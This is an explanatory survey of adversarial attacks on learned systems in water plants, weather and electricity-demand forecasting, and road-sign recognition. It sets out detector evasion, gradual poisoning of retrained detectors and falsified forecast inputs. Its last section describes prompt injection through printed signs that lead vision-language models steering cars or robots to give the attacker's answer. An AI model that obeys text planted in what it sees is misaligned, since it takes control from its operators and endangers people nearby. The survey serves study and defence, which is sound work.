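A white-box attacker can run a copy of the detector to find sensor values that hide the attack. The attacker picks the sensor with the largest error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the best one. The attacker repeats this with whichever sensor now has the largest error, until the average error falls below the detector's threshold.

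A black-box attacker can't safely test values on the real detector, so they eavesdrop on normal traffic and train an autoencoder on it. They then pass each abnormal set of readings through the autoencoder, which pulls the readings towards normal.

The table shows the detector's recall (the share of time steps under attack that it flagged) on WADI. Without concealment, recall was 0.68.

| Sensors the attacker could alter | Replay | White-box search | Black-box autoencoder |
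|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Those of one local controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying old sensor readings hides an attack very well if the attacker can replace every reading. If the attacker can replace only some of them, replay can make the attack easier to detect than if the attacker hid nothing. For example, if the level sensor shows yesterday's steady value while the flow meter shows water flowing in, the readings are inconsistent and the detector's error grows. With 30 sensors replayed, the detector caught 89% of the attack steps.

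In tests by Erba and colleagues, replay sometimes helped and sometimes hurt an attacker who controlled only some of the sensors. On BATADAL, replaying 25 of the 43 readings raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94, but replaying only one controller's readings lowered it to 0.36. On WADI, replaying ten or fewer sensors helped the attacker somewhat. The paper nevertheless concludes that replay backfires on an attacker who controls less than 95% of the sensors.

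The white-box search needs far fewer sensors. Altering four of the 82 cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. These were the best four for each attack, chosen from the sensors that an attacker with full control had changed most often. A real intruder could alter only the sensors connected to the controller they had reached. Under that restriction, the detector's recall against the white-box attack was again 0.12 on WADI but 0.34 on BATADAL.

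Since recall counts time steps, a value of 0.12 means the detector still flagged about one in eight attack time steps. A single alarm may prompt someone to check the tank.

The black-box attacker needs little data. On BATADAL, an attacker who could alter all the readings cut the detector's recall to 0.14 after learning from a full year of normal operation, and to 0.22 after learning from a twentieth of that data. The method also worked against two other types of neural network, reducing recall from 0.63 to 0.12 for one and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the other.

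Erba and colleagues then tried both of their methods on the running WADI plant. The detector caught four of five unconcealed manipulations of the process, but none when either method altered the sensor readings. But the attacker in this test could alter the readings of all 62 sensors in use, and the detector's training data covered only 15 hours of normal operation.

### Delayed commands and mislabelled data

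Erba and colleagues call their work the first systematic study of evasion against this type of detector. Later attacks are not limited to falsifying readings. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that delays the messages between a controller and its equipment without changing their content. A valve that closes slightly late lets in too much liquid, and correcting the mistake takes extra valve movements. The attacker wants to spoil the product and wear out the equipment gradually.

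Two programs learn the attack by trial and error. One decides when to act and how long to delay messages, and the other picks which messages to delay. Their reward rises with the disturbance they cause and falls with the risk of detection. The researchers trained both programs in simulation, then ran them on a physical rig with industrial controllers and two reservoirs that feed a mixing tank. The paper presents water treatment as the target, but the rig runs a general liquid-mixing process.

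Five neural-network detectors caught 84–99% of attacks that delayed messages at random. Against the patient, learned attack, their recall depended heavily on what the attacker knew:

- about 0.70 when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors
- 0.28 to 0.37 with partial knowledge
- 0.001 or less with full knowledge

The detectors' alarms were also unreliable in the black-box test, where about half of them were false.

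The patient attack had a modest physical effect, causing errors of about 3% in the quantities the controller was meant to hold, compared with 9% for a more aggressive version that was easier to detect. In a validation run, the equipment went through about 8% more operating cycles than normal. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to transfer best to blending, dosing and filtration, where ordinary variation can hide small delays. In tightly timed machinery, a delay of even a few milliseconds might be noticeable.

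Moradpoor and colleagues studied detectors that also monitor the electricity a plant's pumps use. Their virtual plant simulates chlorination, using hot water in place of chlorine, and records the pumps' voltage and current alongside flow, temperature and tank level. The detectors learn from examples labelled as attacks or normal events, unlike an autoencoder trained only on normal operation.

An attacker can poison such a detector by switching labels in its training data, so that it learns to treat attacks as normal. Moradpoor and colleagues switched up to 70% of the labels at random and also tried choosing which labels to switch. In separate tests, they altered the inputs of trained detectors, partly with the fast gradient sign method, which works like the attack on the three-sensor alarm. Some detectors held up better than others, but they conclude that an attacker could use these methods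 to evade detection. Someone who can relabel most of a utility's training data already has extensive access, so the results at the higher rates are probably better evidence of how well the detectors tolerate bad data than of what a likely attack would do.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

An attacker can use retraining to shift what a detector accepts, as with the tank alarm that the plant refitted every month. Yet plants may have to retrain. Kravchik and colleagues cite work on two datasets recorded at different times on the same test plant, where drift made a detector trained on the older data useless.

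A detector might set its alarm limit at 1.1 times the highest recent reading and exclude any reading that triggers an alarm from its training data. If the highest reading is 100, the limit is 110. An attacker reports 109, which passes, and retraining raises the limit to 1.1 × 109 = 119.9. A reading of 119 then raises it to 130.9. If the attacker continues, the limit passes 200 after seven retrainings, and a reading twice the plant's old maximum no longer sets off the alarm.

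A neural network is harder to shift because it compares the false reading with other readings that are still accurate. The attacker must also keep the network accepting ordinary data, since a sudden run of false alarms could reveal the attack.

Kravchik and colleagues tested poisoning on SWaT data, assuming a different attacker from the one in Erba and colleagues' study. This attacker tampers with a single sensor before its reading reaches the local controller, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value. The controller overfills the tank because that value is abnormal, so making it look normal to the detector would defeat the attack. The attacker therefore has to poison the detector beforehand so that it accepts the abnormal value.

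The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a normal signal and moves it halfway towards the signal planned for the attack.
2. A copy of the detector shows whether this new signal would raise an alarm. If so, the attacker tries a smaller step.
3. If the signal passes, the attacker feeds it to the plant and the detector retrains on it.
4. The attacker repeats the process from the new signal until the planned attack itself would pass.

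This requires full knowledge of the detector. The other method calculates how each change to the training data would affect the trained model, but it did no better on SWaT.

The simpler method hid all seven of the tank-level attacks in the test when the detector examined two successive readings at a time. It did so after 1 to 11 poisoning samples, each a whole stretch of false signal. With a detector that examined 30 readings at a time, the method hid six of the seven attacks, after 5 to 39 samples. The detector in these experiments retrained after every sample, but at a plant that retrains once a week, 39 samples would take nine months. Kravchik and colleagues point out that staff are more likely to notice a long attack and that natural drift can undo its poisoning.

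The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Each detector modelled only three or four of SWaT's 51 signals, which left few true readings that could expose the false one. In four of the seven attacks, the alarm threshold was 0.2 on signals scaled to a range of 1, although a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on SWaT. The researchers tested the attacks only on recorded data, not at a running plant.

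### Has the attacker already broken in?

An attacker who can rewrite a plant's readings has usually broken in already, and may be able to do serious damage without deceiving any machine-learning system. Erba and colleagues assume an attacker on a control network where decades-old devices may not support authentication, so the attacker can send commands as well as falsify readings. In Pasikhani and colleagues' study, the attacker has to get between a controller and its equipment by exploiting a software flaw, tapping the cable or using a badly configured network switch. In both cases the attacker faces the detector only after gaining this access, and a given plant may not have a detector.

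The real incidents that Moradpoor and colleagues recount support this objection. Verizon reported in 2016 that intruders had changed the chemicals used to treat tap water at an unnamed utility. In 2019, a former employee of the Post Rock Water District in Kansas logged in with credentials that the utility had never revoked and disabled the procedures that make the water safe to drink. Neither account involves deceiving a learned detector. Intrusions at water utilities have continued, including one in Mexico in 2025–2026.

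The attacker whom Kravchik and colleagues describe is a partial exception. Sensors may be spread over a large area while the controller sits in a guarded building, so someone can replace a sensor or send false data down its cable without entering the guarded network. The attack still succeeds because the controller follows a fixed rule and acts on whatever level reading it receives, and the learned detector is still only the second obstacle.

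Concealment gives the attacker time, which is the best reply to the objection. In one SWaT attack, the false water level rises by a millimetre a second, so half a metre takes over eight minutes. An early alarm would give an operator a chance to stop the pump before it runs dry. Concealment matters even more for the wear-out attack, whose small errors have to accumulate over many batches.

Concealment helps an attacker much less in a fast attack. One manipulation in the live WADI test lasted only a minute, while the detector averaged its errors over five minutes. Erba and colleagues report the share of time steps flagged, but the delay before the first alarm would measure more directly how much time an attacker gains.

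### What the defences cost in false alarms

Operators can make poisoning harder by lowering the alarm threshold, which limits how far each false signal can move the detector. Kravchik and colleagues found that this increased the number of samples the attacker needed and made some attacks impossible. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 had no drawback on SWaT, but that dataset covers only eleven days at a controlled test plant. A utility whose operations change with seasons and repairs may not be able to set the threshold as low. In Erba and colleagues' live test, seven hours of normal operation produced two false alarms lasting ten minutes each.

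Having the detector examine longer sequences of readings also helps, but Kravchik and colleagues found that it lowered the F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms. The score fell from 0.846 for single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40.

They also combined a detector that used short sequences with one that used long ones. On artificial signals, the larger of two test attacks needed 62 poisoning samples to get past the pair, versus 8 and 5 for the detectors alone. But either detector can raise the alarm, so the pair will produce at least as many false alarms as the worse of the two.

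Adversarial training is harder to apply. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not suit a detector trained only on normal operation, because the defender has no examples of attacks to train with. Pasikhani and colleagues, who had such examples, used it to raise F1 by 9–14% against the aggressive attack in the black-box setting. Before that training, most of the detectors scored only about 0.59 against this attack, compared with 0.83 or more against random delays.

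Hand-written checks based on a plant's design can avoid false alarms but still miss attacks. Moradpoor and colleagues describe earlier work on SWaT in which attackers increased false alarms by up to 80% for rules learned from data. Nine rules derived from the plant's design raised no false alarms, but did not detect the attacks.

Authenticating the messages between controllers and the supervisory computer doesn't help if the sensor itself sends false readings, as is also true in a power grid. It also adds some overhead to normal operation, and Erba and colleagues note that an intruder could still alter the data on the machine that runs the detector. Kravchik and colleagues warn that backup sensors offer limited protection against a deliberate attack because they usually share the same location, protection and supplier as the originals. An independent switch, like the one that would back up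 the three-sensor alarm, could still prevent an overflow, but it wouldn't prevent a 3% dosing error or stop a valve from wearing out early.

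## Weather and electricity demand forecasts: changing the prediction through its inputs

People act directly on forecasts, whereas a detector in a grid or water plant only monitors the process. Towns evacuate because of forecasts, and grid operators use them to decide which power stations to start. Forecasters take much of their data from organisations they do not control. A weather service uses satellites that other countries operate, and a grid operator predicting tomorrow's electricity demand may get temperature data from an outside supplier. An attacker who can reach one of these sources may be able to change the forecast without entering the forecaster's own network.

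In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested this kind of attack on GenCast, a machine-learning model from Google that they considered the best available at the time. By changing its inputs, they made it forecast extreme weather that never happened and miss real disasters.

### How GenCast makes a forecast

GenCast represents the atmosphere as a grid of points around the globe, with values for temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities at each point. At the resolution used in the study, the grid has 65,160 points and more than five million values. The model takes the two most recent states, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours later. It then uses its prediction as the newest state and repeats the process, so a two-day forecast takes four rounds.

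In each round, GenCast starts from random noise and removes it in 40 steps, guided by the two known states, until a weather map remains. Models that work this way, including many image generators, are called diffusion models. A different starting noise gives a slightly different forecast, so a weather service can run the model several times and see how closely the results agree. The random starting noise also makes an attack harder, because the false input has to work for whatever noise the model starts from.

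### Merging observations into one grid

Weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft rarely take measurements exactly at the grid points. Satellites mostly detect radiation, from which the weather service has to infer temperature and humidity. A procedure called data assimilation turns all this into one consistent grid. It starts from a short forecast based on earlier data (the background) and corrects it with new observations, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. In the simplest case, with one temperature x and one observation, it picks the x that minimises

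(x − b)² / σ_b² + (x − y)² / σ_y²,

where b is the background value, y is the observation, and σ_b and σ_y are their typical errors.

Suppose the background forecast is 18 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a satellite reading is 20 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees. The best estimate is 18.4 °C. If an attacker raises the satellite reading by 1 degree, the estimate rises by only 0.2 degrees, and other observations nearby would reduce the effect further. However, the 0.2-degree error feeds into the next background forecast, so it can persist after the false reading has been replaced.

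The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), backed by 34 states, receives around 800 million observations a day. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 million of these pass quality control and become available to the centre's physics-based forecasting system, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 contributing satellites from US agencies, 14 from European agencies and 3 from Chinese agencies. No single forecaster can inspect all of these sources directly.

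### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in the GenCast study may want to cause economic damage with false wind forecasts, spread panic about an invented disaster, or cause deaths by hiding a real one. The attacker is assumed to have white-box knowledge of the model. This assumption is much easier to meet here than for a control centre's private detector, because developers have published many of the leading weather models. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the open release of another.

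The attacker can also slightly alter the merged grid, as if they controlled one satellite in polar orbit. Such a satellite scans the whole Earth about every 12 hours, so its data can affect every grid point. Someone could gain control of the data through an insider, by tampering with transmissions, or by breaking into a ground station or the satellite. The country that operates the satellite could also falsify the data without breaking into anything.

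The changes must stay within the normal uncertainty of weather data. For every variable, they must average zero across the globe, and their standard deviation must not exceed a small limit ε. Imgrund and colleagues allowed the attack to increase noise by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the usual gap between the short forecast and the merged result. They could not determine how much a single satellite contributes, so they derived this limit from the total of about 100 contributing satellites, and they consider it conservative.

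### Working backwards from the wanted forecast

The attacker writes down a score A that gets lower as the forecast approaches the one they want, then solves

minimise A( f(Xₜ + δₜ, Xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁) ),

where Xₜ and Xₜ₋₁ are the two latest states, δₜ and δₜ₋₁ are the changes to them, and f is the whole forecasting procedure. To invent a storm over London, for instance, A can be the lowest wind speed forecast anywhere in the London area, with a minus sign in front. Minimising A then raises the wind across the whole area.

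As with the three-sensor alarm, the attacker needs to know how the output responds to a small change in each input. Calculating this through all 40 noise-removal steps in each of four rounds would take too much computing power, so Imgrund and colleagues replaced the 40 steps with two, at noise levels drawn at random from the upper and lower parts of the range. The attack repeats the calculation 50 times with fresh random noise. Each time, it adjusts the input slightly, then shifts and shrinks the changes where needed to keep them within the limit. The attack ran on a server with four graphics processors.

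### Invented storms and a redirected hurricane

The researchers picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random moment in 2022 for each. They tried to produce forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain there by altering the input data from two days earlier. A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold based on the top 1% of past deviations.

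| Forecast | Average noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | Average change at the 0.25% limit | Share of attacks a noise test would detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s (111 km/h) | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain or snow over 12 hours | below 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

The attack adds less than 0.1% noise. Imgrund and colleagues summarise this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the optimisation does not limit how many of the five million values may change. An attacker would have reason to stay well below the 0.25% limit, since a forecast 25 degrees above normal would attract attention at any weather service.

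Two earlier attacks on diffusion models did much worse. Neither produced extreme wind or rain within the noise limit, and only one produced extreme heat. Every invented event was forecast two days ahead, so the results do not show whether longer forecasts are easier or harder to manipulate.

To test whether the attack could hide real disasters, the researchers applied it to forecasts of three past events, two and a half days before each one peaked. The forecast for Cyclone Amphan in 2020 lost all its rain over the target region, and the intermediate maps showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea, which looks plausible. The attack also removed the European heat wave of 2006, but it overshot, and the forecast gave 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the researchers lowered the predicted wind near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The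 forecast track moved to that point, although the attack targeted only wind and the researchers located the storm by its air pressure.

### The test for added noise

If an attacker adds a small error to weather data, and that error is independent of the error already there, the total barely increases because the squares of independent errors add. For example, if the data have a typical error of 1 degree and the attacker adds an independent error of 0.1 degrees, the total is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005 degrees.

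Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the natural error is constant and known exactly. Even so, a standard statistical test for excess noise would have caught at most 3.1% of the attacks. It would have caught over 95% of the attacks made with the two older methods, except for one method's temperature attacks, of which it would have caught 46%.

This test only measures the total amount of noise. The optimiser arranges the attacker's changes to push the forecast in a chosen direction, so a test for their spatial pattern might do better. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) found in *FABLE* that existing attack methods disturb the way neighbouring readings normally vary together. They designed an attack that preserves more of this relationship by putting most of the change into fine local detail. Attackers would therefore try to pass a pattern test too.

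### Other learned weather models

The weakness extends beyond diffusion models. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, a different type of model that is hardly affected by random noise in its input. With full knowledge of the model, they made its next-day forecast resemble a chosen weather map from four days later. This attack alters every variable across the globe, and they concede that a meteorologist could readily spot it. They therefore restricted it to temperature, then to South America, and required the changes to be smooth. The restricted attack still shifted the forecast in the target area, but they show this with example maps rather than a success rate over many cases.

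Deng and colleagues tried to produce even more local effects, such as a false forecast of rain over a farming region. They note that an attacker with the right investments could profit when farmers delay planting and crop prices move. They also describe work by Chichifoi and colleagues on poisoning a temperature model that several parties train jointly without sharing their data. Corrupting a small subset of the participants distorted predictions over large areas.

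### From the merged grid to a real satellite

In the GenCast experiments, the attacker edits the merged grid, but a real attacker could edit only the observations that go into it. They would have to find false radiation readings that still produce the intended pattern in temperature, wind and pressure after quality control and blending with other data. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that their tight noise limit makes up for it. The limit keeps the changes small, but an attacker using one satellite might still be unable to produce the right pattern.

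The optimiser also starts from the finished grid, whereas a real attacker has to send false readings before that grid exists. The attacker could predict the grid with a short forecast, but its errors would be much larger than the changes they want to make. The attack works despite GenCast's internal randomness, but the experiments do not test whether it would also work despite this kind of error.

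The attacker may also have to repeat the attack, since weather services issue new forecasts several times a day and a single false one could soon be out of date. Imgrund and colleagues note that repeating it might even help, because assimilation carries earlier errors forward and an attacker could spread the changes over several days.

An attack would be much harder without the model's weights. A black-box attack often takes 1,000 queries or more, and 1,000 queries would take about 500 days on a system that produces one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could instead train a surrogate model on the published forecasts, but that would also be slow because they cannot choose the inputs.

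Newer systems may remove the merging step. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that predicts the weather directly from observations in real time, though it uses only some of the available data. With such a model, an attacker could calculate how each satellite reading affects the forecast, without an intermediate step, as Imgrund and colleagues anticipated. The model would also have no physics-based background forecast to pull a false reading back towards a sensible value.

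### What weather services run in 2026

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three learned or partly learned global models into operation on December 17, 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). NOAA says one of them combines AI with physics-based forecasts. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) state in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that NOAA made the basic model by fine-tuning one from Google. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an attacker who had only Google's original would have a surrogate for NOAA's model, though probably a good one.

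ECMWF runs a learned system alongside its physics-based one and announced upgrades to both in May 2026, according to Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026). It is also developing learned models with 17 national weather services. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* notes that the learned systems now in operation still rely on conventional data assimilation. Britain's Met Office is more cautious; its *Exploring future forecasting* says that physics-based models still underpin its forecasts and severe weather warnings, while its scientists assess Google's WeatherNext 3 experimentally.

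NOAA's learned weather models are meant to supplement its physics-based models, not replace them, according to a spokesperson quoted by Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. Forecasters can therefore still compare the two. If a learned model suddenly shifted a hurricane's predicted track away from New Orleans and the physics-based model did not, they would have a reason to look closer.

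Imgrund and colleagues doubt that such comparisons are enough. If a service consults the physics-based model only when the learned one predicts an extreme, it would never check a forecast from which an attacker had removed the storm. Disagreement between the models also doesn't prove an attack, because learned models sometimes detect real extremes earlier. The first objection matters less while services run both kinds of model all the time, but it would matter more if they cut back the physics-based runs to save money. Both kinds of model may also start from the same falsified data. The researchers tested their changes only on GenCast, so it is unknown how a physics-based model would respond.

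Some people already get forecasts made by machine-learning models from sources other than a weather service. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced the model's use in Search, Maps and Gemini, where users may not see another forecast for comparison.

Imgrund and colleagues also considered adversarial training, but expect it to require too many resources or reduce accuracy. Using only trusted data sources would lower the risk but make forecasts less accurate. Falsifying satellite data would be a new step for attackers, but they have broken into weather agencies before. Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 intrusion that compromised four NOAA websites and temporarily disrupted satellite images.

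### Electricity demand: a few degrees of false temperature

Grid operators forecast demand a day ahead because large power stations take time to start. The forecasting model uses past demand, the calendar and the weather, and an attacker may find the weather data easier to reach than anything inside the grid. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) altered only the temperature data, which they assumed the operator gets from an online weather service.

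Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters. An attacker with records of past demand and weather can train a surrogate model and use it to work out the attack. One who can query the real model can instead change each temperature input and measure the effect on the forecast, as with the three-sensor alarm. Chen and colleagues note that such queries are possible where a company sells demand forecasts as a service.

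They tested both methods on Swiss data from 2015 to 2017, when demand was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. Three neural networks had average errors of 1.5–1.7% on unaltered data. When the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C), the errors rose to 9–13% with the surrogate and 12–13% with queries. Even a change of 1 °F (0.6 °C) sometimes moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts.

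### How the error becomes a cost or a shortage

Suppose tomorrow's peak demand will be 9,000 megawatts and the operator schedules enough stations for the forecast plus a 3% reserve. With an accurate forecast, the operator schedules 9,270 megawatts of capacity. If an attacker lowers the forecast to 8,000, the operator schedules 8,240 and is 760 megawatts short at the peak, and may have to disconnect some customers (load shedding). If the attacker raises the forecast to 10,000, the operator meets demand but has started unnecessary stations.

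Chen and colleagues simulated these decisions with seven power stations. Raising the forecast increased costs, on some days by four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. Lowering it with false temperatures within the 4 °F limit caused load shedding on 27–31% of days over ten weeks. On 86–90% of days, the scheduled stations could not increase output fast enough to follow real demand.

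The owner of an expensive power station could profit from a high forecast, because the grid operator might otherwise leave that station off. Traders who know a forecast is false could also bet against it, much as they could with false grid measurements.

*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, added transmission lines and separate demand forecasts for different places. On a simulated grid with 14 buses, an attacker who knew the network and could change temperature data by 5 °F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 days. Falsifying the forecast at a single well-chosen bus was enough to cause it on over 40 days. The grid had more than one and a half times the capacity needed for the yearly peak, so the shortages occurred because the operator had not scheduled enough power stations. In a one-day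 example on a grid with 118 buses, changing a few forecasts overloaded lines and caused load shedding.

These figures probably overstate the real effect. The simulated operator could use only the power stations scheduled the day before, while a real one can revise the forecast during the day, start fast gas turbines or buy power from neighbours. In the first study, the surrogate was also trained on the same data as the real model, and the researchers say that less or different data could weaken the attack.

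### Wind power and later work

An operator has to schedule enough power stations to cover demand minus the expected output of wind and solar power. Overstating tomorrow's wind power by 1,000 megawatts therefore creates the same shortage as understating demand by that amount. This gives an attacker another reason to change a wind forecast, although neither the GenCast study nor the demand studies trace a false weather observation through to a power shortage.

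Deng and colleagues say that later studies of energy forecasts mostly applied standard evasion methods to weather inputs and ignored how conditions at neighbouring places are related. They tried one such method, designed for wind power forecasts, on a model that predicts rain. It produced the false rain forecast they wanted for Iowa, but it also visibly changed the input far from the target. Imgrund and colleagues criticise earlier work on renewable energy for assuming an attacker who can directly alter the finished forecast or the records of past generation. Such an attacker needs much more access than one who supplies a few false temperatures.

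The follow-up study on demand recommends anomaly detection and statistical methods that tolerate bad data. A simpler check is to buy temperatures from two independent suppliers, which would expose a 4 °F change if the two normally agree more closely than that. The operator could also compare the forecast with actual demand on past days that had the same temperatures. A forecast 1,000 megawatts below the demand on all of those days would probably stand out, even if every temperature looked normal.

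## Road traffic: misleading sign recognition and signal control

Road signs stand in public, where anyone can stick something on them that a car's camera will capture. Some traffic signals also adjust their timing in response to messages from passing vehicles. In both cases, an ordinary road user can supply false input without entering a carmaker's or city's network. Changing a weather or demand forecast, by contrast, requires an attacker to reach data from a satellite or a supplier.

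### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known attack on sign recognition, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a neural network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*).

Earlier attacks altered digital images, often by amounts too faint for a camera to pick up, and they changed the background as well. On a road the attacker doesn't control the background, and the sign looks different to the camera at every distance and angle. The researchers therefore looked for a single pattern that works on average across many views:

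minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + P + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ).

Here δ is the pattern, and M is a mask that confines it to certain patches of the sign. The xᵢ are photographs of signs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light, plus artificially cropped or brightened versions. Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign in photograph i. J measures how far the output of the network f is from the target answer y*, and P penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The first term keeps the pattern small.

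Averaging over distance changes which pattern is most effective. Suppose one pattern fools the network 99% of the time from 2 metres but only 5% from 12, while another fools it 80% of the time from both. The first is better on close-up photographs, but over the whole approach it averages 52% and the second 80%. The mask also helped disguise the pattern, because the researchers shaped it like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

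The researchers tested the stickers on two networks they had built. The table shows how often each network read the stop sign as the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

| Test | Network trained on US signs | Network trained mostly on German signs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing camera, 15 positions up to 12 metres away | 100% | 80% |
| Phone camera in a car driving up at 20 mph or less | 84.8% | 87.5% |
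| Images cropped less precisely | 70% | 60% |

The last row matters because in the other two tests the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand, whereas a car needs a detector to find the sign in the scene first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, though Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to one detector. They also had white-box knowledge of the networks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs and no inside knowledge.

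### Attacks on commercial cars

Results from one car model are weak evidence about others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent models. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, by agreement with the manufacturers, do not say which four they used.

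Researchers rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, all meant to stop a car from detecting a sign. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models, since carmakers do not publish their own, and drove every car past every altered sign three times.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid it | Does the car remember a sign it has seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
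| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, both on all three runs, and the other 28 failed. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. One of the two successes used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest reported transfer rate (18.9%). The attack with the highest reported rate (89.8%) had once worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed every time in these tests. Published transfer rates were evidently a poor predictor of whether an attack would work on a given car.

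Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes all sales by all five candidate brands, but they tested only four of those brands, with one model from each, so "at least" seems too strong.

### What a car's memory does to an attack

The last column of the table comes from a separate test. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

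This makes hiding a sign much harder, because one good look is enough for the car. Suppose that on the way to the sign there are m moments at which the car could detect and store it, and that the attack works at moment i with probability fᵢ. The chance of hiding the sign all the way is

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ,

while the chance of making the car see a sign that isn't there is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

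If an attack has an independent 50% chance of fooling the sign recognition system at each of five moments, it will hide a real sign at all five about 3% of the time, and make a nonexistent sign appear at least once about 97% of the time. Averaging the success rate over frames would give 50% for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to the older attacks in white-box tests on research models. Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the sign in 57% of frames on average but would have hidden it for a whole approach only 6.6% of the time, partly because it worked in just 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres away. Another team had published both a hiding attack and a fake-sign attack. On six models they were not developed on, the hiding attack scored 12% and the fake sign 64%. These results are calculations, and the tests on the four cars did not include fake signs.

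Storing signs in memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without this feature displayed the sign in all its tests, and the only car that missed a sign has it. The researchers also drove at 5 mph for safety. At that speed a 50-metre approach takes 22 seconds, compared with under 4 at 30 mph, so a car that stores what it sees had far more chances to detect the sign than it would in traffic, and the attacks might do somewhat better on a real road.

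Successful attacks only kept a stop sign off the car's display, and the driver could still see the sign through the windscreen. The danger is greater when drivers have come to rely on the display or when the car reacts to signs by itself, as Wang and colleagues say some Teslas do. A map of sign locations would be an obvious second source, but the researchers found no evidence of any source besides the camera in 12 of the 13 brands known to offer camera-based sign recognition.

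### Vehicles that obey written words

The systems in these cars match camera images against a fixed list of signs. Some newer designs for cars, drones and robots instead send the images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its answer, such as an instruction to brake, then goes to the controls. Developers hope that such a model will handle situations it wasn't trained for. But the model can also read text in the images, so words on a sign can serve as a prompt injection.

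*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who displays a printed sign and never touches the vehicle or its software. This black-box attacker can query the same model beforehand and knows the task description that the developer gave it. Not every sign works, and in one example the model ignored a sign but obeyed the same word in different colours. The attacker therefore uses a search program to try different words and colours. Because the attacker can't know exactly which image the camera will take, the program looks for a sign that works across a set of photographs.

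The researchers tried this on DriveLM, a research design for autonomous driving, and on a small robot car facing an obstacle. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The search program had not used these driving scenes before.

| Test | Model | No sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, driving scenes | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
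| DriveLM, driving scenes | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

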